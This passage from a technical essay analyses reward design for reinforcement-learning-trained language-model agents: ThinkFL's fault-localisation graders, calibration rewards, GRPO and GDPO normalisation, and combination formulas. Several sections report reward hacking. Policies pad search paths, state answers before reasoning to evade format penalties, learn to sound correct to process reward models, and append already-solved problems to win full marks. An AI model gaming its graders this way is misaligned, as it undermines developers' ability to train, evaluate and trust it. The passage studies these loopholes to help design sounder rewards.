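| Trained on correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Same, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The model trained only on correctness was wrong 37% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.37, the score it would get by always claiming to be certain. RLCR reduced the calibration error to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. But a model can get a low calibration error by stating its average accuracy every time. At 62.1% accuracy, this would give a Brier score of 0.24, so RLCR's Brier score of 0.21 shows only a moderate ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The separate classifier did nearly as well, but it requires training and running a second model.

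The proofs describe the best possible policy, not the one that training produces. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* makes the same point and advises checking calibration on held-out data. Calibration may fail under standard GRPO because dividing by the standard deviation can undo the proper scoring rule.

Suppose that in a different outage, the probability that A is the cause is 0.70, and two rollouts name A with confidences of 0.70 and 0.90. If A is the cause, the rewards are 0.91 and 0.99, and the advantages are −1 and +1. If it isn't, the rewards are −0.49 and −0.81, and the advantages are +1 and −1. Since A is the cause in 70% of such outages, the overconfident rollout has an average advantage of +0.40. Without the division, its average is 0.70 × 0.04 − 0.30 × 0.16 = −0.02, so training correctly discourages it.

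Thieme (2026), in *Calibrated Reinforcement Learning for LLM-Guided Perturbation Screen Design*, turned off this division, following the RLCR recipe. The student project trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict whether turning down one gene changes the activity of another. Adding the Brier term to a correctness reward lowered the calibration error from 0.062 to 0.054, a difference within the margin of uncertainty.

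Another run left out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Its F1 score, which measures how well it finds the genes that do change, fell from 0.58 to 0.43. Thieme reports that this model learned to predict "no change" every time with high confidence, which earns a high Brier reward when most genes don't change. A calibration reward therefore doesn't by itself make a model look for rare cases. This model must still have predicted some changes when its F1 was 0.43, since F1 would otherwise have been 0.

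The Brier term may also be unnecessary when other rewards train confidence. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines it with rewards for diversity and for coverage at chosen levels of risk, and reports that removing the Brier term had little effect or helped.

### A confidence for every candidate

RLCR as described scores one answer. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extend it to a list of $K$ different answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier score:

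$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} a_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i - a_i)^2$$

If only one answer can be correct, a format rule also requires the confidences to add up to at most 1. For the list "A, B, C" with correct confidences of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.15, the expected reward in the outage is 0.85 − 0.18 = 0.67. Giving A a confidence of 1 and the others 0 lowers the expected reward to 0.57.

The developer has to fix $K$, because a model that could choose the list length could dilute the average Brier score, just like ThinkFL's penalty. A alone with a confidence of 0.50 would have an expected reward of 0.25, and adding nine absurd answers with a confidence of 0 would raise it to 0.475. Summing the Brier scores instead of averaging them would remove this gain. Each real candidate with the right confidence would then add $p^2$ to the expected reward, which is 0.04 for B and 0.0025 for E, and absurd answers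 would add nothing.

Puri and colleagues tested the method on DDXPlus, a medical dataset in which several diagnoses can be acceptable. They compared one output containing three answers with three separate outputs from a model trained by ordinary RLCR. The single output contained more correct diagnoses on average (0.77 compared with 0.65) and used fewer tokens (510 compared with 1,378). However, its top answer was correct in 43% of cases, compared with 55% for ordinary RLCR. On questions with missing paragraphs, the top answer was about as accurate as ordinary RLCR's.

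The reward may explain the drop on DDXPlus, since it gives the same score for a correct answer anywhere in the list. Puri and colleagues took the first answer as the top one because they had observed that the model usually treats it as the most likely. A developer who wants the first answer to be correct more often could add a position score or sort the answers by their stated confidence. Sorting helps only if the confidences are accurate enough to distinguish the candidates.

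### When a long list is useful

A long list can be legitimate. Puri and colleagues give the example of a patient with fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, who might have appendicitis or a kidney stone. A doctor who considers both can order a blood count and a urine test and use the results to decide between them. Hua and colleagues' two-stage task uses the first list similarly, to determine which tests to request.

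How much an extra candidate costs depends on how people use the list. If a doctor orders a test for every candidate at once, each test costs money even if an earlier candidate is right. Suppose a test costs 8% of the value of finding the cause. In the outage example, candidates A to D are then worth testing and E is not. Subtracting 0.08 per item from the hit-anywhere score produces the same list.

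An engineer who checks suspects one at a time stops after finding the fault. Listing E therefore adds work only in the 5% of outages where A to D have all been ruled out, and in those E is certain to be the cause. For this use, a grader should deduct points for the wrong suspects ranked above the true cause, as the linear score does, and for every suspect on the list when the cause is missing. ThinkFL's recall formula doesn't make the second deduction, so a list of ten wrong suspects scores the same as a list of one.

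The list's length should also depend on the evidence. Hua and colleagues' models added rare diseases to every case, whatever the patient's symptoms, so those entries were padding. If a model names one candidate when the measurements are clear and six when they conflict, the engineer can judge from the length alone how clear the measurements are. Calibrated confidences would let the model keep unlikely candidates in the list, because the engineer could see that E has a 5% chance and decide whether to check it.

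## Scoring the reasoning path and the format

A grader can score a model's tool calls as well as its final list. This helps when outcome rewards are sparse and the position scores in a group tie. *RLVP* (2026) notes that when no rollout completes a proof, a score for progress can still distinguish between them. In ThinkFL, the calls must also be valid, because each query depends on the result of the previous one.

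Users want evidence as well as a correct answer. In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026) tested seven proprietary models on finding faults in data pipelines. On average, the models named the right cause in 48% of cases. In 18% of its correct answers, however, a typical model had opened less than half of the objects that connect the cause to the symptom. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests that training on final answers encourages such shortcuts, since guessing and then checking the guess always yields more reward than giving up. Nobody has yet tested this conjecture with a controlled training run.

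A path score can't fix every failure. Zhang and colleagues examined 50 outages in which two existing methods, both running on a small Llama model, ranked the wrong component first. One method had retrieved the data on the true cause in 42 of them. The other had done so in 24, and in 19 it stopped searching too early or too late. Scoring the path might help with those 19.

### ThinkFL's route grader

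The route grader in ThinkFL looks at where the true cause appears on the path. For a path of $L$ steps, the score is

$$P = \begin{cases} \min\left(\dfrac{p}{L-\mu},\ 1\right) & \text{if the cause appears at step } p \\[2ex] \min\left(\dfrac{L}{D_{\max}},\ 1\right) & \text{if it does not appear} \end{cases}$$

Zhang and colleagues reason that a cause near the end of the path suggests a well-refined search. The tolerance $\mu$ allows for a few checks that confirm the diagnosis. If the path misses the cause, a longer search may still have gathered useful evidence, so the score increases with the path's length. The team sets $D_{\max}$ to 10 but gives no value for $\mu$. The examples below use $\mu = 2$.

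| Path | Route score |
|---|---|
| 6 steps, cause at step 5 | 1.00 |
| 6 steps, cause at step 2 | 0.50 |
| 6 steps, cause missed | 0.60 |
| 10 steps, cause at step 2 | 0.25 |
| 10 steps, cause missed | 1.00 |

A six-step path that misses the cause scores higher than one that reaches it at step 2, and a ten-step path that misses it gets full marks. $D_{\max}$ is also the step limit in ThinkFL's algorithm (though the paper elsewhere gives the limit as 20 rounds), so a model can get full marks by using all its steps without reaching the cause. The traces in the main dataset are at most five levels deep, so a direct walk to the bottom takes fewer than ten steps.

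The first line of the formula also affects the order in which a model checks possible causes. Suppose it checks all five components in the outage example, one per step. The expected route score is 0.60 if it goes from the most likely to the least likely, A to E, and 0.93 in the reverse order, because A is usually the cause and then comes last. An engineer would want the model to start with the most likely component. The model could avoid the lower score by stopping soon after it reaches the fault, which the formula is meant to encourage, but it may need the extra steps to rule out the alternatives.

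The formula also fails on very short paths. It divides by zero when $L$ equals $\mu$, and with $\mu = 2$ it gives a score of −1 to a one-step path that finds the cause.

All of this follows from the formula as printed. Zhang and colleagues don't report that any model padded its path, and their code may handle short paths separately. The route score has a weight of only 0.2, compared with 1 for recall, although GRPO can magnify its effect when the ranked lists get equal scores.

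Their results also don't show that the route grader helps, because their ablation compares whole training stages rather than individual components. The stage that used the grader raised the average MRR from 54.4% to 62.9%, but it also introduced the penalty for unsupported and repeated suspects and dropped a reward for varied paths.

### Valid calls and varied paths

The first stage of ThinkFL's training combines the recall grader with a format grader, which checks that each tool call has a name and validly structured arguments, and that each suspect has the required fields. Malformed outputs get a lower score, but the paper gives no formula.

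A program can make these checks with little compute, and persuasive wording doesn't help a model pass them. But they don't measure whether a call was worth making. In one existing method that Zhang and colleagues tested, the small Llama model made many valid calls but ranked the right component first in only 2.65% of cases, compared with 34.19% for the larger Qwen-2.5-Plus using the same tools. Once every rollout has the correct format, the format score no longer affects training.

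The second stage rewards variety. The training program shows the model the same case several times and keeps a record of its earlier paths. After removing repeated calls from a new path, the *diversity grader* gives a high score $A$ if the path is new and correct, a lower score $B$ if it is new but wrong, and the lowest score $C$ if it is already on record. The paper specifies only that $A \gg B > C$. (Its text describes $B$ as the score for a correct path with slight variations, but its algorithm gives $B$ to new paths that fail.)

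A correct path used a second time therefore gets a lower diversity score than a new path that fails. Zhang and colleagues weighted recall slightly more than diversity to keep the model from collecting rewards for noisy or irrelevant paths. The effect depends on the values, which they don't state. The table assumes scores of 1, 0.3 and 0.1, and weights of 0.6 for recall and 0.4 for diversity. It also assumes that a list is correct only if the cause is in first place.

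| Path | Position of the cause | Recall | Diversity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | first | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| New | second | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.66 |
| Repeated | first | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| New | missing | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.18 |

With these values, a new path that fails completely earns far less than a repeated correct one, but a new path to a slightly worse list earns more than the repeated one. The grader also treats two calls as the same only if their tool and parameters are identical, so shifting the timestamp in a metrics query might be enough to make an old path count as new.

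During this stage, the average diversity reward rose from 0.3 to about 0.5 in the first 300 steps and then to about 0.7 in the next 100. The model's responses grew to around 500 characters over the first 300 steps, or 3,000 with tool results included, and then lengthened rapidly as the diversity reward rose faster. Zhang and colleagues take the longer outputs as a sign of more exploration. They warn that too much diversity can dilute effective paths, so they added the third stage.

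Test results after the second stage are mixed. On one dataset, the share of cases with the cause in the top five rose from 33% to 54%, while the share with it in first place fell from 25% to 22%. On another, the top-five share fell from 86% to 65%, while the first-place share rose from 30% to 61%. Average MRR rose by about 6 points, but the evaluation did not include a model trained for just as long without the diversity reward.

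### Penalties for skipping or misplacing the reasoning

A grader can also deduct points for reasoning that breaks the rules. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, applied this to multiple-choice medical questions. The model had to reason inside one pair of tags and answer inside another. Earlier research had found two ways in which models evaded this, by simply stating the answer in the reasoning block or by reasoning outside it. Their reward is

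$$R = 1.0\,R_{\text{binary}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{answer}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{structural}}$$

$R_{\text{binary}}$ is 1 for a right answer in the correct format, 0 for a wrong answer in the correct format and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The paper doesn't define it for a right answer in the wrong format, the case that matters most for hacking.

For $P_{\text{answer}}$, a separate model converts the reasoning block into a vector and compares it with the vectors of phrases such as "the correct answer is". The penalty equals the highest cosine similarity if that exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. $P_{\text{structural}}$ is a fixed penalty for putting too many words before the reasoning block.

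If a model states the right answer immediately, with a similarity of 0.8 and $R_{\text{binary}}$ = 1, it earns 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. Careful reasoning that ends in a wrong answer earns 0, so stating the answer immediately remains attractive if reasoning doesn't improve the model's accuracy.

Both penalties are also easy to avoid. The similarity is computed over the whole block, so surrounding the disclosure with other text would probably lower the similarity. Text after the reasoning block is not penalized. Neither penalty depends on whether the reasoning is sound.

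Tarek and Beheshti trained Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B on 1,000 MedQA questions and tested them on 200 others. They also used 200 health questions from a different benchmark. The "violations" columns give the share of responses that broke either rule.

| Model | Accuracy, MedQA | Violations | Accuracy, other benchmark | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 41% | 3% | 18% | 30% |
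| Llama, imitation training | 41% | 11% | 20% | 32% |
| Llama, with composite reward | 42% | 6% | 15% | 36% |
| Qwen, untrained | 10% | 60% | 12% | 57% |
| Qwen, imitation training | 34% | 23% | 19% | 45% |
| Qwen, with composite reward | 40% | 5% | 19% | 20% |

The violations fell clearly for Qwen on both benchmarks. For Llama, they fell from 11% to 6% on MedQA, a drop of about ten responses, and rose on the other benchmark. The untrained Qwen's accuracy of 10% is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many of its outputs probably had no readable answer, and some of its later gain in accuracy must come from better formatting.

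The same detectors that set the penalties also counted the violations, so a model that learned to evade them would appear to have improved. In a separate test with several thresholds, violations fell from 13% to 2%, but nearly all the violations were structural. The answer detector flagged at most 1% of responses even without the composite reward, so this test provides little evidence about early disclosure.

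The other evaluations add little. Fifteen people without clinical expertise compared responses from the trained and untrained Llama, and preferred the trained model 74 times and the untrained one 25 times. That is about three times as often, not "more than five times" as the paper claims. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalties from that of the imitation training. Two language models also judged 50 responses, but their scores for format and reward hacking were almost uncorrelated. One judge, MedGemma, rated a response as compliant even though the response gave its answer before any reasoning and diagnosed salicylate poisoning in a patient with normal salicylate levels.

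The later paper *RLVP* found that training on such a penalty without an outcome reward reduced task success to zero with every random seed, since a model can avoid every penalty by doing nothing. It recommends pairing each penalty with credit for the desired behaviour and penalising only what a program can verify.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses a language model to keep its list of penalties short, because overlapping penalties punish the same behaviour several times. Tarek and Beheshti's formula has this overlap, since a wrong answer with an early disclosure can lose 1 point through $R_{\text{binary}}$ and another 0.4 through $P_{\text{answer}}$.

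### Learning to display what the grader scores

A grader can score the steps themselves instead of their format. A *process reward model* is trained to estimate whether each step of a solution is correct. It gives more frequent feedback than a single outcome score, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that if it rewards steps that merely look plausible, the policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

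*Reward Under Attack* (2026) trained a policy against one process reward model, and the reward climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With another, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%. Rephrasing the solutions without changing the reasoning lowered the reward enough to suggest that nearly half of the gain came from style.

Models also exploit scores that depend on how much they write. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model earned rewards for critiques that matched those of human reviewers. When scored on recall, the model wrote far too many critiques. When scored on F1, which also counts precision, it eventually repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a reward that included the average score of the steps led the policy to write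 more and more steps. Without format rules, the policy failed the given problem, then appended an already solved one and received full marks from the grader.

Designers have responded by penalizing repetition. *VAGEN* (2025) compares an agent's description of its surroundings with the true state. Its agents had learned to reuse sentences that once scored well, so it deducts 0.1 when a description is both repetitive and inaccurate. The grader in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) deducts 0.3 when the reasoning repeats itself without reaching the right answer.

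Even with reasonable process scores, a model's reward can rise while its answers become less accurate. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) trained a search agent on the sum of separate scores for correctness, search behaviour and apparent support from sources. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the reward rose to about 0.50, while exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. About 88% of the answers still appeared to have support. Verma then multiplied the behaviour scores by a factor that is 0 for a wrong answer and 0.73 for a perfect one, so that wrong answers no longer received any reward from those scores.

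Removing the behaviour scores altogether did not work either. The agent trained only on correctness made needless searches until its training collapsed. It is unclear which of the scores prevented this, because the runs that removed them one at a time were never completed.

Other results on process scores are mixed. In *ScalePRM*, with format rules in place, a process-aware reward beat training on correct final answers alone on every benchmark. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) found it useful to rank diagnostic runs both by whether they named the cause of a fault and by how accurately they traced its spread. But *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) found that a reward for retrieving documents that contain the answer was unnecessary, and that the agent performed worse as this reward was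 given more weight.

### Checks tied to evidence

A model can't pass a path check as easily just by displaying a path if the check uses records that the model did not write. *STAR* (2026), a framework for repairing the diagnoses of software agents, describes three properties that a claimed path should have. If a model blames component A for a slow web page, calls between components should connect A to the page, A's trouble should begin before the page slows down, and the retrieved data should support each link. A program can check all three against the system's records. ThinkFL's route grader checks only where A appears in the path and how many steps the path has.

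*A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists two checks for search agents. One rewards the agent if its summary of its findings contains the correct answer, but the agent writes the summary and could insert a guess. The other gives the collected evidence to a second model and scores that model's answer, so the evidence has to be useful to that model. The second check works only if the agent can't add its own text to the evidence.

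Kwok and colleagues built their check on deliberately injected faults. Because they know which object they broke, they can derive the chain of objects from the fault to the symptom. The tools record every object that the model opens. If $V$ is the set of opened objects and $\pi$ is the reference chain, the evidence scores are

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|V \cap \pi|}{|\pi|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|V \cap \pi|}{|V|}$$

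A correct answer counts as supported if recall is at least 0.5. A model can reach a recall of 1 by opening everything, so precision matters too. If it opens ten objects to cover a chain of three, its precision is 0.3, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.46. If it opened only one unnecessary object, its F1 would be 0.86.

They then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and rewarded evidence recall when the answer was correct. On about 500 held-out cases, accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.7%, and the share of correct answers without enough support fell from 16.3% to 5.4%. Imitating reference paths instead lowered accuracy to 17.1% and raised the unsupported share to 52.1%. The comparison doesn't include a model trained with GRPO on correctness alone, so the accuracy gain may not come from the evidence reward. On a separate fixed test, a related training procedure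 raised a stronger model's accuracy only from 58.6% to 60.6%.

The check also has limitations. It accepts only one reference chain, and in 7 of the 64 test tasks, a model that follows a direct route to the fault can fall below the threshold. It records what a model opened but not whether that information influenced the answer. In the main test, all 105 correct answers to cases without an explicit error had enough support, so the unsupported correct answers all came from cases with one. Further tests suggest that models often took the answer from the wording of the error, which may be a sensible shortcut when the cause appears in the message.

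A similar check would suit ThinkFL's second test system, where Zhang and colleagues injected the faults themselves. For real outages, they ask engineers to record only a timestamp and the cause, so someone would also have to reconstruct how the failure spread.

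## Combining the components into one reward

GRPO compares rollouts by a single number, so a grader that scores position, evidence and format has to merge those scores. How it merges them determines whether a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another.

### Sums, products, minimums and gates

For example, a grader might score three rollouts, X, Y and Z, for the same outage. It gives each a reciprocal rank and an evidence score, which is the share of the relevant records that the model opened. The "gate" in the last column averages the two scores but counts evidence only if the model ranks the true cause first or second.

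| Rollout | Reciprocal rank | Evidence | Average | Product | Minimum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Y | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Z | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Order, best first | | | X, Z, Y | Z, Y, X | Y, Z, X | X, Y, Z |

Each formula produces a different order. Under the average, Z's evidence score more than makes up for ranking the cause lower than Y does. Any low score pulls the product down, so X comes last although it is the only rollout that ranks the cause first. The minimum depends only on the weakest component, so Z would still score 0.33 if the model had opened every remaining record. With the gate, a list with the cause in third place can't outscore one with the cause in the top two, however good its evidence is. Evidence can still make up for a lower rank among lists that pass the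 gate. For example, a list with the cause second and perfect evidence would score 0.75 and beat X.

In a sum, giving evidence a weight of 0.2 means a full evidence score adds as much to the reward as 0.2 points of reciprocal rank. In a product, the same weight multiplies every reward by 0.2, and GRPO cancels that factor when it divides by the standard deviation. To make evidence count for less in a product, a developer has to use an exponent. If the evidence score is raised to the power 0.2, the rewards for X, Y and Z are 0.72, 0.44 and 0.32, which puts them in order of position.

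Products, minimums and gates also produce more ties. If every rollout misses the cause, the reciprocal rank is 0 in all of them, so all three formulas give a reward of 0 and the group provides no training signal. An average would still reinforce the rollouts that gathered more evidence, which helps a model that can't yet solve the task but also lets it earn reward without ever solving it. Verma addressed this problem in his search agent by making the behaviour scores depend on correctness.

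Training in stages avoids choosing an exchange rate. The developer rewards one component until the model has learned it and then switches to another. A stage that rewards only evidence would favour Z, then Y, then X, and a later stage that rewards only position would reverse that order. The later stage may undo the earlier one, because good evidence is no longer rewarded.

### OpenAI's multigrader

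OpenAI's fine-tuning service includes a tool for such formulas, the *multigrader*. In the documentation's example, a model extracts a name and an email address from a text. One grader scores the name by its fuzzy similarity to the reference, another gives the email 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, and the multigrader averages the two scores.

According to the documentation, multigraders are useful when a correct answer requires several things to be true at once. An average doesn't enforce this, because an output with the right name and the wrong email still earns 0.5, as does one with the right email and a completely wrong name. If the email has to be right, the developer can write `name * email` instead, which gives 0 for any wrong email. The multigrader accepts the usual arithmetic operators, powers, and functions such as `min`, `max` and `floor`, so it can express all the formulas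 in the table above. For example, `floor(x + 0.5)` acts as a gate on a score $x$ between 0 and 1, giving 1 if $x$ is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

OpenAI has announced that it is deprecating graders, along with the evaluation and fine-tuning workflows that use them. The arithmetic is the same in an open-source training library, where the developer writes the formula as ordinary code.

### ThinkFL's weighted sum

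Zhang and colleagues combine their graders in a weighted sum:

$$S = \alpha R + \beta P - \gamma H$$

$R$ is the recall score for the position of the true cause, $P$ is the route score for the path, and $H$ is the penalty for unsupported and repeated suspects. The weights are $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.2$. The paper gives no values for the two coefficients inside $H$, so the size of the penalty is unknown.

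The recall score falls by 0.1 with each place, so a full route score adds as much reward as moving the cause up two places in the list. A rollout that lists the cause first and has a route score of 0.25 gets 1.05, while one that lists it second and has a full route score gets 1.10, although an engineer would probably prefer the first. The route score can also make a failed search score higher than one that finds the cause. If a missing cause gets a recall score of 0.1, as the printed formula suggests, then a ten-step search that never reaches the cause gets 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.30. A ten-step search that reaches the cause at step 2 and lists it ninth gets 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25 (with a tolerance $\mu$ of 2 in the route score).

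Only the last of three training stages uses the sum $S$ as the reward. The table shows the average MRR over six test sets after each stage, for two starting models of the same size.

| Stage | Reward | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recall and format | 48.51 | 37.02 |
| 2 | Recall and diversity | 54.42 | 42.93 |
| 3 | $S$ | 62.93 | 52.91 |

Both models improved by similar amounts at every stage, so the gains are probably not specific to one starting model. But each stage also added training time, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from changing the reward and how much from training longer.

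They compared the finished Llama model with much larger models that followed the same diagnostic procedure without any training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of these, reached an average MRR of 52.9%. It ranked the right component first in 35.7% of cases, while ThinkFL did so in 48.8%. ThinkFL took 3.4 seconds per case and Claude took 56. TraceRank, a statistical method that works on records of requests, was the strongest existing method for locating failures, with an average MRR of 42.2%. It beat ThinkFL on one of the six test sets, by 76.8% to 67.1%.

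These comparisons show what training on the task can do for a small model. They provide little evidence about the grader, because none of the competing models was a small one trained with a simpler grader. The paper also doesn't describe how the cases used for reinforcement learning were kept apart from the test cases, which come from the same dataset.

A transfer test avoids that problem. Zhang and colleagues set up Train-Ticket, a booking system with 41 services, injected ten types of fault and ran ThinkFL without retraining it. ThinkFL ranked the right component first in 61.2% of cases, compared with 44.9% for mABC and 41.3% for RCAgent, two existing methods based on a larger language model. So the model learned something that carries over to other systems. However, the faults were easier, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The average MRR of mABC was about 30% on the main dataset and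 61% here, although, as noted earlier, the MRR figures for this test exceed their possible maximum.

Apart from the stages, Zhang and colleagues varied only the maximum number of steps in a search. The Llama model improved a lot as the limit rose to four steps and a little more as it rose to ten, while the Qwen model improved almost not at all beyond two. They never removed only the route score or only the penalty. To measure what each contributes, they could repeat the third stage with $R$ alone, with $R$ and $P$, and with $R$ and $H$, running each version several times.

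### How normalization cancels a small weight

Under standard GRPO, a weight of 0.2 makes the route score a minor influence only while the other components differ between rollouts.

Suppose four rollouts all miss the cause, with a recall score of 0.1 each, no penalty, and paths of 3, 5, 8 and 10 steps. The route score for a missed cause is the path length divided by 10, so the totals are 0.16, 0.20, 0.26 and 0.30. Their mean is 0.23 and their standard deviation is 0.054, which gives advantages of −1.30, −0.56, +0.56 and +1.30.

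As with the length penalty in groups where every rollout fails, the size of the weight doesn't matter here: the advantages would be the same with $\beta = 0.02$ or $\beta = 2$. The longest unsuccessful search gets an advantage about three quarters as large as a single correct rollout among four would get under a reward of 1 or 0.

If the ten-step search instead finds the cause near the end of its path and lists it first, it earns 1.20, and the advantages become −0.68, −0.59, −0.45 and +1.73. The eight-step failure is now only 0.23 above the three-step failure, compared with 1.86 when all four failed. The weight works as intended in this group because the recall score accounts for most of the standard deviation.

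Lowering $\beta$ therefore can't stop a model from padding its searches in hard cases. A developer could instead gate the route score, so that it counts only when the cause is in the list. The four failures would then tie at 0.1 and leave the policy unchanged. The developer could also discard groups whose recall scores tie, even if the totals differ. Variants such as Dr. GRPO, which skip the division, give advantages of −0.07, −0.03, +0.03 and +0.07 here, and these shrink as $\beta$ is lowered. But skipping the division can cause other problems, as an experiment with tool calls shows.

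### Normalizing each reward separately

In January 2026, researchers at the chip company NVIDIA proposed changing the order of the calculation. Standard GRPO adds up the components and then normalizes the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalize each component within the group first and add them up afterwards. If $r_k^{(i)}$ is the score of rollout $i$ on component $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that component, then

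$$A_k^{(i)} = \frac{r_k^{(i)} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}, \qquad A^{(i)} = \sum_k w_k A_k^{(i)}$$

A last step normalizes these sums over the whole training batch, which contains many groups, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This keeps the advantages from growing as a developer adds components. It scales all groups alike, so it doesn't change their relative strength.

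GDPO preserves information that GRPO loses. With two rollouts and two rewards of 0 or 1, GRPO gives the same advantages whether the better rollout wins on one reward or both. GDPO makes the advantages twice as large when it wins on both. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to describe images, describes the general problem for continuous scores. Under GRPO, with the other rollouts held fixed, any two outputs with the same total get the same advantage, however different their component scores are.

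A group of four shows the difference. One score is 1 if the model ranked the cause first, and the other is 1 if it opened enough of the evidence.

| Rollout | Cause first | Enough evidence | Total | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

The GDPO column leaves out the batch step. GDPO scores the correct answer higher than the well-supported wrong ones only because correct answers are rarer in this group. If two rollouts had been correct without enough evidence and one had been wrong with enough, the wrong one would have received +0.73. GDPO therefore rewards whatever is unusual within a group, and a developer who cares more about correctness still has to give it a larger weight.

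Liu, Dong and colleagues also claim that GDPO produces nonzero advantages in groups where all totals are equal. In their example, three rollouts score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. The claim is wrong when the weights are equal. If two rewards add up to the same total for every rollout, one falls by as much as the other rises, so their normalized values are opposites and cancel. All three advantages in the example are therefore 0, as they are under GRPO.

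### What GDPO changed in training

The method was tested on three tasks. In the first, two small Qwen2.5 models were trained to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The table shows results on a separate benchmark, averaged over five training runs.

| Model and training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
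| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B, untrained | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO did modestly better on every measure. More strikingly, the model trained without the division by the standard deviation never learned the required format (0%), although it learned to make about as many correct calls. The correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward, which may have left the format reward with too little influence, but the paper doesn't establish the cause. Dropping the division therefore keeps a small weight small, but it may also prevent a small component from having any effect when it matters.

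The second task was competition mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Staying within the limit was easier to learn than answering correctly. Under both methods, the smallest model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness reward fell at first and then recovered. After about 400 steps, its correctness fell again under GRPO but kept rising under GDPO.

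Across three models and five test sets, GDPO had fewer answers over the length limit than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and the same in one, which falls short of the paper's claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO. GDPO's largest accuracy gain over GRPO was on the AIME competition, where both methods lowered DeepSeek-R1-1.5B's accuracy, from 29.8% before training to 23.1% with GRPO and 29.4% with GDPO.

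In the third task, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote programs. With rewards for passing tests and for short answers, GDPO's share of tests passed was 1 to 3 percentage points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods had almost the same pass rates, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and more of its answers were within the length limit.

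### Gates compared with weights

Liu, Dong and colleagues used the mathematics task to test whether lowering the weight on length reduces its influence on a model's answers. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The share of overlong answers hardly changed at 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25. The length reward kept its influence because the model could easily earn it at almost any weight.

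They then added a gate so that a short answer earned the length reward only if it was correct. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME.

| Length reward | Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | untrained | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For any short answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For any short answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| For short, correct answers | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
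| For short, correct answers | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the gate, accuracy rose under both methods, and the model used more tokens on problems that needed them. Only the combination of GDPO and the gate beat the untrained model. AIME has 30 problems, so differences of a few points are uncertain even with 16 attempts at each, but GDPO's results on the other test sets mostly moved the same way. With the gate in place, lowering the length weight also steadily raised the share of overlong answers, as expected.

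The length of a ranked list poses a similar problem, because a model can shorten its list much more easily than it can find the cause. If short lists were rewarded only when they contained the cause, a model that always named a single suspect would earn nothing for brevity whenever it was wrong. This would also remove the pressure towards short lists in groups where every rollout fails. But the model wouldn't learn how many suspects to list in such hard cases, since all the failures would earn the same.

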